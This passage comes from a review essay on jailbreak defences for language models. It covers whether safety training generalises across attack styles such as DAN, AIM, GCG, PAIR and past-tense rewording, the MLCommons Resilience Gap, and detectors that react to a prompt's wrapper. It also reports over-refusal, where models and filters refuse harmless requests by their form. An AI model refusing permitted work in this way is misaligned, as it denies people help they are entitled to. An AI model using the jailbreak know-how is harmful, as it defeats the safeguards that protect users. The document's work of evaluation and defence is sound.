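These results show strong protection against new requests, and the adaptive attacks show that it extends to new wording. The results are much weaker evidence about protection against new styles. Han and colleagues deliberately left ciphers and optimised suffixes out of the saved attacks. The adaptive attacker could have tried other styles, but it was instructed to use creative framings and scenarios, and its first examples came from the training jailbreaks.

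The attacker was also a small model with 7 billion parameters, so the zeros in the table don't rule out a successful attack by someone with more resources.

The gpt-oss-20b row shows why a low attack success rate isn't enough. After training on fixed refusals, the model resisted every attack, but its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 62.6% to 3.5%. That resistance has little value because the model had become nearly useless. With the new method, the model scored 57.6%.

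The new method did more damage to Qwen3-8B, lowering its score on the same questions from 57.1% to 37.9% and its score on MATH-500, a mathematics test, from 80.8% to 59.2%. The loss of ability is therefore not "minimal" for every model, despite the paper's title.

### Training on some styles and testing on others

In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) tested attack styles that were not used in training. They took 2,949 harmful requests from nine public datasets, labelled them by topic and put them into 20 attack styles to create Egida, a dataset of 61,830 prompts. They divided both the topics and the styles between training and testing.

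The training set had 11 styles, including a change to the past tense, requests for technical reports, distracting tasks and nested fictional scenes. The test set had nine, including the DAN role-play jailbreaks. The training topics included cybercrime and violent crime, while the test topics were illegal weapons and substances, non-violent crime, and health. The test requests, topics and styles were therefore all new to the model.

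Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues trained two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of Qwen 2.5 with direct preference optimisation, using at most about 6,400 examples per model. Each example had a prompt, a safe answer and an unsafe answer that the model itself had given. The training made the safe answer more likely relative to the unsafe one.

Attack success on the test set fell by 10% to 30%, apparently in percentage points. For most of the models, the first 2,000 examples produced most of the drop. The largest training runs would have cost about $3 for a small model and $20 for a large one. This is good evidence that cheap training can give some protection against styles that weren't in the training data.

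The results differed much more between styles than between topics. The most resistant styles also differed from model to model, even within one family, so a developer couldn't use one model's results to predict exactly where another would remain weak. *Jailbreak Foundry* found similarly uneven results.

The researchers also tested whether variety matters by training models on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 12 styles. (Only 11 training styles are listed, so the twelfth may be requests with no attack.) More styles reduced attack success in some cases, but not significantly. Adding examples had a stronger effect. The researchers note that this contrasts with Mazeika and colleagues' view that diverse attacks may be necessary.

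The two findings may be compatible because the experiments tested different attacks. Mazeika and colleagues trained on gibberish suffixes and found smaller gains against fluent prompts, which look completely different. In Egida, both the training and test styles are mostly readable templates that people wrote. A model trained on one readable template may learn much of what it would learn from another, so training on a variety of them would help less.

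The choice of test styles also limits what the result shows. Seven of the nine are variants produced by one method, FuzzLLM, and the main score is an average over styles, so a model that learned to resist FuzzLLM prompts would do well on most of the test. At least one test style also closely resembled styles used in training, because ReNeLLM has two variants in the training set and another in the test set.

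Some of the test styles may also have appeared in the models' earlier training. Meta and Alibaba had already trained these models for safety, and DAN was well known by the time they released them. The new training might have strengthened an existing defence against DAN. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show that a model can resist a style nobody has trained it on.

Llama 3.1 70B was the safest model after training, but it also refused harmless requests most often. On OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous, its refusal rate rose above 20% after training on nearly 4,000 examples. The other three models' refusal rates stayed fairly stable with Egida. In another experiment with 50,000 examples, the smaller Llama model refused 35% of the main OR-Bench set and 70% of a harder set, while the larger Qwen model's refusal rate remained stable.

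Over-refusal therefore probably explains part of the large Llama model's improvement, but not all of the improvement across the four models. The refusal figures are approximate because the researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues advise developers not to mix harmless data into safety training, because every mixture they tried made the model less safe. This seems to conflict with the results of Jiang and colleagues, who nearly eliminated over-refusal by adding harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. But those prompts teach a model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones written in the same style, which the general conversations used by Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues don't.

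### The experiments compared

The size of the improvement can't be compared directly across these experiments because the models, judges and attacks all differ. The training data and what was new in the test matter more.

| Study | Trained on | New in the test | Change in attack success | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues, 2024 | GCG suffixes, renewed throughout training | Other attack styles | Down to 5.9% under GCG, with smaller gains against PAIR and TAP | Some protection reaches other styles, but less reaches dissimilar ones |
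| Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024 | The companies' own refusal training | A change of tense | Up from 1% to 88% with 20 attempts, until training included the new tense | A small rewording can get around refusal training |
| Xu and colleagues, 2026 | HarmBench | Harmful goals | Down by a reported 26.1 percentage points, with doubtful data for one model | Protection probably reaches new requests |
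| Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, 2025 | 11 styles and six topics | Nine styles and three topics | Down by 10% to 30% | Protection can reach new styles, at least among readable templates |
| Han and colleagues, 2026 | 100 requests in role-play jailbreaks | 100 requests in the same format | Down from 32–38% to 0–1% | Protection within one style can be almost complete |

The most impressive result, Han and colleagues' near-zero attack success rate, comes from a test that used the same attack style as the training. When the style changed, the gains were smaller or varied more. This is consistent with models learning to refuse more than just the training prompts, but not harmful requests in every phrasing.

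### How both sides can be right

The Egida results suggest that training on some attack styles helped against others. PAIR, the change of tense, and Nasr and colleagues' attacks on trained defences suggest that this protection was limited. Both can be true because training can make a new style succeed less often without blocking it completely, which leaves attackers with some attempts that work.

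The evidence suggests that training on some attack styles often gives some protection against others, whereas the earlier worked example assumed that training on four styles had no effect on a fifth. Suppose training reduces the fifth style's success rate from 40% to 25%, while the other four fall to 2% as before. The developer can correctly claim a 15-point improvement on a style absent from training. The benchmark average falls to (4 × 2 + 25) / 5 = 6.6%.

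An attacker who uses the fifth style still succeeds a quarter of the time. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%, down from over 99% before the training. The training makes a casual user who tries once much less likely to succeed, but it barely reduces a persistent attacker's chance. How much the carry-over matters therefore depends on who is attacking and how much harm one success could do.

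The two sides also tend to have different kinds of new attack style in mind. A different role-play template and a cipher can both be "unseen", but the template is much closer to a training set full of role-play. There is no agreed measure of distance between attack styles, so researchers can report which styles they tested but not how far a defence has generalised.

Training on a much larger scale has the same problem. GPT-Red's wider range of attacks should leave fewer styles completely unfamiliar, but OpenAI's adaptive tests mostly used new tasks and new wording from that same attacker.

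A more informative experiment would train separate copies of one model, each on a single style, and test every copy on every style. For training style *i* and test style *j*, researchers could report:

carry-over from *i* to *j* = (drop in success of *j* after training on *i*) / (drop in success of *j* after training on *j*)

A value of 1 would mean that training on the other style helped as much as training on the test style itself, and 0 would mean that it didn't help. The copies would need the same number of training examples and similar rates of over-refusal, because differences in either could be mistaken for effects of attack style. With 20 styles, this would require 20 training runs and 400 tests per model. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues estimate that a run costs a few dollars, so most research groups could afford the training.

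## Does the model recognise the harm or the wrapper?

When training lowers attack success, the model may have learned to detect a harmful request inside a jailbreak, or to refuse any prompt that looks like a known attack. Researchers can disagree about which it has learned. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.6 had become better at resisting malicious instructions. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* that other trained defences reacted mainly to the form of the text.

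The attack success rate can't show whether a model recognised the harm or the wrapper, because it counts all refusals the same way. A model that reacts to the wrapper will refuse harmless requests that share it, and an attacker can avoid the refusal by changing the wrapper.

### The Resilience Gap

MLCommons introduced a measure called the Resilience Gap in version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark:

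Resilience Gap = safe-response rate on plain requests − safe-response rate on the same requests under attack

For version 1.0, Maple and colleagues sent 264 plain requests to eight open-weight models and then sent the same requests inside jailbreaks. They used twelve attacks but analysed eleven, because the judge couldn't assess one reliably. The models responded safely to 88.92% of the plain requests and 81.35% of the attacked ones, an average gap of 7.57 percentage points.

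A positive gap means the attacks made a model less safe. A model with a gap of zero can still be unsafe, for example if it gives unsafe answers to 30% of requests in both conditions.

The average gap was much larger for small models than for large ones. The three small models averaged about 21 points, so the overall average implies that the five large ones averaged slightly below zero. GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps because they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. In version 0.5, by contrast, MLCommons found that none of the 39 models had a jailbreak score equal to its ordinary safety rating.

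The gap also depends on the type of harm.

| Type of harm | Unsafe, plain | Unsafe, under attack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

Under attack, the unsafe rates for all 11 types of harm were between 14.78% and 22.66%. Maple and colleagues explain this similarity by arguing that attacks have the most refusals to bypass where models normally refuse most often. This is plausible, but the judge may also have contributed. If it wrongly flagged a similar share of safe responses to every attack as unsafe, that would also make the rates more similar.

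### Possible reasons for a negative gap

Maple and colleagues offer several explanations for the negative gaps and say that their results can't distinguish between them.

One possible explanation is that the models recognised the jailbreaks by their form. Llama 3 answered 39% of Chu and colleagues' plain questions but none of them inside the AIM wrapper, so it would have had a gap of −39 points.

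Another possible explanation is that the models didn't understand the disguised requests. If a model can't decode a cipher, it gives a confused and harmless reply, which the judge counts as safe. This is probably not the main reason, because it fits small models better than large ones, and all three negative gaps belong to large models.

The judge could also be wrong. Let *u* be the true share of unsafe responses, *m* the share of unsafe responses that the judge misses, and *f* the share of safe responses that it flags. Then:

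measured unsafe rate = *f* + (1 − *m* − *f*) · *u*

If *m* and *f* are the same with and without an attack, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (1 − *m* − *f*). With the published error rates of 16.4% and 37.9%, the multiplier is 0.457, so constant errors would shrink the gap by more than half but couldn't make a positive gap negative.

If the judge's error rates differ between plain requests and attacks, they can create a false gap between the measured unsafe rates. Suppose that 10% of responses are unsafe in both conditions and the judge flags 5% of safe ones. If it misses 10% of unsafe responses to plain requests but 40% of those to attacks, because some are in code, the measured unsafe rates are 13.5% and 10.5%. The attacks then appear to lower the unsafe rate by 3 points, although they changed nothing. Maple and colleagues measured the judge's errors on 859 responses generated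 with ten attacks, but they give no separate error rates for plain requests.

They also mention genuine robustness, which explains a gap near zero better than a negative one. A model that recognised the harm equally well in both conditions would be equally safe in both. To be safer under attack, it would have to become more cautious because of the wrapper.

Chance may also play a part. With an unsafe rate of about 11%, a sample of 264 requests has a margin of error of nearly four percentage points.

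Different data would test each explanation.

| Explanation | Data needed |
|---|---|
| The model refused the jailbreak's form | Refusal rates for harmless requests in the same wrappers |
| The model didn't understand the request | The share of harmless wrapped requests that it completed correctly |
| The judge made different errors under attack | Human labels for plain and attacked responses from each model |
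| Chance | More requests, and several responses to each |

MLCommons could begin by publishing how many of the safe responses were refusals, because its judge already checks for refusals first. If most of the safe responses to encoded prompts were confused replies, the models' safety training would have had little to do with them. Maple and colleagues say they may test refusals caused by the wrapper separately from those caused by the harmful request.

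### The two-by-two test

To separate the effects of harm and form, a tester can send harmful and harmless requests, each both plain and wrapped. Let *R* be the refusal rate in each of the four conditions. Two differences are then useful:

effect of harm inside the wrapper = *R*(harmful, wrapped) − *R*(harmless, wrapped)

effect of the wrapper alone = *R*(harmless, wrapped) − *R*(harmless, plain)

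If a model recognises harm, the effect of harm should be large and the effect of the wrapper should be small. The invented models below all refuse 95% of wrapped harmful requests, so they all have an attack success rate of 5% if every non-refusal counts as a success.

| Refusal rate | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plain | 95% | 80% | 95% |
| Harmful, wrapped | 95% | 95% | 95% |
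| Harmless, plain | 2% | 2% | 60% |
| Harmless, wrapped | 4% | 93% | 62% |
| Resilience Gap | 0 | −15 | 0 |
| Effect of harm inside the wrapper | 91 | 2 | 33 |
| Effect of the wrapper alone | 2 | 91 | 2 |

Model A recognises harm, Model B recognises the wrapper, and Model C refuses too many requests of every kind. The Resilience Gap singles out Model B but can't distinguish Model A from Model C. Only testing with harmless requests shows that Model C refuses so much that it is nearly useless.

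The harmless requests should closely match the harmful ones, or the model could tell them apart by topic. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests with harmless counterparts, so a tester could put both sets in the same wrappers. The tester should report results separately for each attack style, since a model may recognise one famous wrapper and judge requests in other wrappers by their content.

The tester should also check the quality of the answers, because a model that answered every harmless request badly would still pass a test that only counts refusals. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* measured refusals of harmless requests written in jailbreak styles, but not how good the answers were.

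However, some wrappers aren't neutral. A wrapper may tell the model to ignore its safety rules, and a model could reasonably object to that even when the request is harmless. The best response would usually be to answer the request and disregard the wrapper.

### A detector that reacted to the wrapper

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) ran the missing half of the test on their own detector, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activity while the model processes a prompt. If the classifier's score exceeds a threshold, the system pushes the model towards refusing.

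Bosco and Srinivasan first trained the detector on plain harmful requests and on harmless requests worded to sound harmful. In the attack tests, only the harmful requests came in jailbreak wrappers, so a detector could get a perfect score by recognising the wrapper. When they put harmless requests in the wrapper too, the detector flagged 78% of them.

They then added wrapped prompts to the training data, with the harmless ones labelled as harmless. The detector stopped flagging wrapped harmless requests and still flagged every wrapped harmful one. They repeated the test on other models, including Zamba2, where they read from two places inside the model.

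| Model | Fired on wrapped harmless requests, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 78% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 0% |
| RWKV-6 | 0% | 0% |
| Zamba2-7B, attention output | 100% | 0% |
| Zamba2-7B, Mamba output | 100% | 100% |

The correction barely changed attack success, which fell from 15% to 14% on Mistral. Both versions of the detector fired on every wrapped harmful request, so they would have looked equally good to someone who checked only attack success.

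Bosco and Srinivasan also pushed Falcon-Mamba towards refusal on every prompt, without using the detector. One type of attack succeeded 5% of the time, the same rate as when the detector was in control. But the model refused 86% of harmless requests when pushed on every prompt, compared with 12% both with the detector in control and with no defence.

The detector learned from wrapped prompts much like those in the test, so the 0% figures show little about other wrappers. RWKV-6's detector passed the harmless test without any correction. But in another experiment, it caught every harmful request in plain form and missed all of them inside a different wrapper, the DAN role-play. The Falcon-Mamba detector wrongly flagged 21% of a harder set of harmless requests from OR-Bench.

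A model can also recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it. According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), models have separate internal signals for whether a request is harmful and whether to refuse it. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harm signal in place, while some persuasive ones weakened both. *HARC* (2026) found that the two signals diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B and suggests that some successful jailbreaks exploit this.

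These two failures probably need different fixes. If the harm signal is still there, the developer needs to connect it more firmly to refusal. If a persuasive story has removed it, the model needs to get better at recognising harm. Both count as successful attacks, and outsiders can't tell them apart without access to the model's internal activity.

### How often models refuse harmless text by its form

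Li and colleagues explain why training can produce refusals by form. Let *z* be the training label, "attack" or "harmless", and *φ*(*x*) a surface feature of prompt *x*, such as the presence of a certain word. The danger arises when:

*I*(*φ*(*x*); *z*) ≫ *I*(intent of *x*; *z*)

Here *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about the other. If nearly every attack in the training data contains the same few words, a model can label the data correctly by learning those words, without learning anything about intent.

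Text position can be such a feature, since many training sets put the injected instruction near the end of the prompt. Li and colleagues joined two harmless exam questions from MMLU, a test covering many subjects, and counted how often models refused each one. They compared ordinary models with versions trained with StruQ and SecAlign, two published methods for resisting prompt injection.

| Model | Defence | First question refused | Second question refused |
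|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

Neither question contained an attack, so the second question's position must account for most of the difference. Testing the defended models on single questions would have missed the problem. Li and colleagues also inserted single words common in attacks into harmless prompts, which raised false refusals by up to 50%. Technical words of similar length had no such effect.

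Nasr and colleagues' trained attacker succeeded against StruQ every time, despite StruQ's over-refusal. A defence can therefore refuse a large share of harmless text and still fail against an attacker who avoids the features that trigger refusals.

Filters have similar problems. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested seven prompt-injection detectors, three of which they trained themselves. One had an F1 score above 0.98 on data like its training set. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) It still blocked about a third of the harmless security-related prompts from public collections.

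Shire and Kim found no threshold at which any of their three detectors had an F1 of at least 0.95 and blocked no more than 10% of these harmless prompts. At the best settings, the detectors still blocked between 23% and 28%. The prompts were chosen to be difficult, so a filter in ordinary use would block a much smaller share of harmless traffic.

Shire and Kim also tried the remedy that worked for Bosco and Srinivasan, adding harmless look-alikes to the training data. It nearly eliminated false alarms on look-alikes written for the benchmark, but most false alarms on prompts from outside it remained. The detector had learned to accept one kind of look-alike, much as a model can learn to resist one style of attack. Shire and Kim didn't test whether look-alikes modelled on the outside prompts would work better.

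Language models also refuse some harmless requests because they are written in a jailbreak style. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) took harmless prompts in jailbreak styles from Jiang and colleagues' dataset and sampled four responses to each. A model with 8 billion parameters refused 17.5% of the time. About 9% of the prompts were refused all four times, but if refusals were independent, fewer than one in a thousand would be. The refusals were therefore concentrated on certain prompts, and a user who tried again would often be refused again.

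Other tests check whether suspicious words alone trigger a filter. *CAPTURE* (2025) used GPT-4o to write harmless requests that contain words that often trigger filters, set in realistic contexts. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested filters on NotInject, an existing set of such requests. IBM's Granite filter flagged 1.77% of prompts with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three, while Qwen3Guard flagged 0% and 3.54%. Two other filters flagged none of the prompts, but a filter that never flags anything would do equally well, so these figures mean little without the share of attacks each filter caught.

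XSTest measures whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two defences that add text to the prompt. Both had average refusal rates below 1% on science, mathematics and programming tasks, but on XSTest one raised the refusal rate by 8.34 percentage points and the other, RPO, by 16.11. A developer who checked only ordinary tasks would have concluded that the defences barely affected users. XSTest doesn't use jailbreak wrappers, though, so a good score on it doesn't show that a model can answer a harmless request inside one.

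### When refusing by form makes sense

Maple and colleagues suggest that refusing prompts with known jailbreak features may increase resilience "with minimal impact on socially beneficial capabilities". The size of that impact depends on who else writes prompts with those features.

Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day. Of these, 200 use a famous jailbreak wrapper, and 190 of those are harmful. Blocking the wrapper stops the 190 harmful requests and refuses ten harmless ones, which users can resend without it. Another 50,000 prompts use role-play, and 500 of those are harmful. Blocking all role-play would stop those 500 but also refuse 49,500 harmless requests. Even a filter that wrongly blocked only 5% of the harmless role-play would refuse 2,475 harmless prompts, about five for every harmful one it could stop.

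A filter for the exact text of AIM is easy to justify because few people need that wrapper for a legitimate purpose, and the filter stops anyone who copies it from a forum. The wrapper is also evidence of what the user wants, so a model might reasonably refuse a borderline question inside a prompt written to defeat safety rules, even if it would answer the same question asked plainly. On this view, some negative gaps reflect sensible caution, and a high refusal rate for harmless requests in that wrapper does little damage.

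The argument for refusing requests because of their form is much weaker when the form has many ordinary uses, as fiction, translation, code and questions about security do. Refusing these harms people such as novelists, programmers and the security staff who study attacks.

It also matters whether the refusal comes from the model or from a filter in front of it. Shire and Kim point out that a user can sometimes get past a model's mistaken refusal by rephrasing or explaining, but a prompt that a filter blocks never reaches the model. A filter that reacts to a prompt's form should therefore have a lower false-alarm rate than the model behind it, or at least show users what to change.

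An attacker can rephrase too, as the success of PAIR and past-tense requests showed. A developer can still keep a lightweight filter for well-known wrappers, as long as it also tests the model with the filter off. Otherwise the filter will stop the known attacks before they reach the model, and the benchmark won't show whether the model can recognise a harmful request in a new form.
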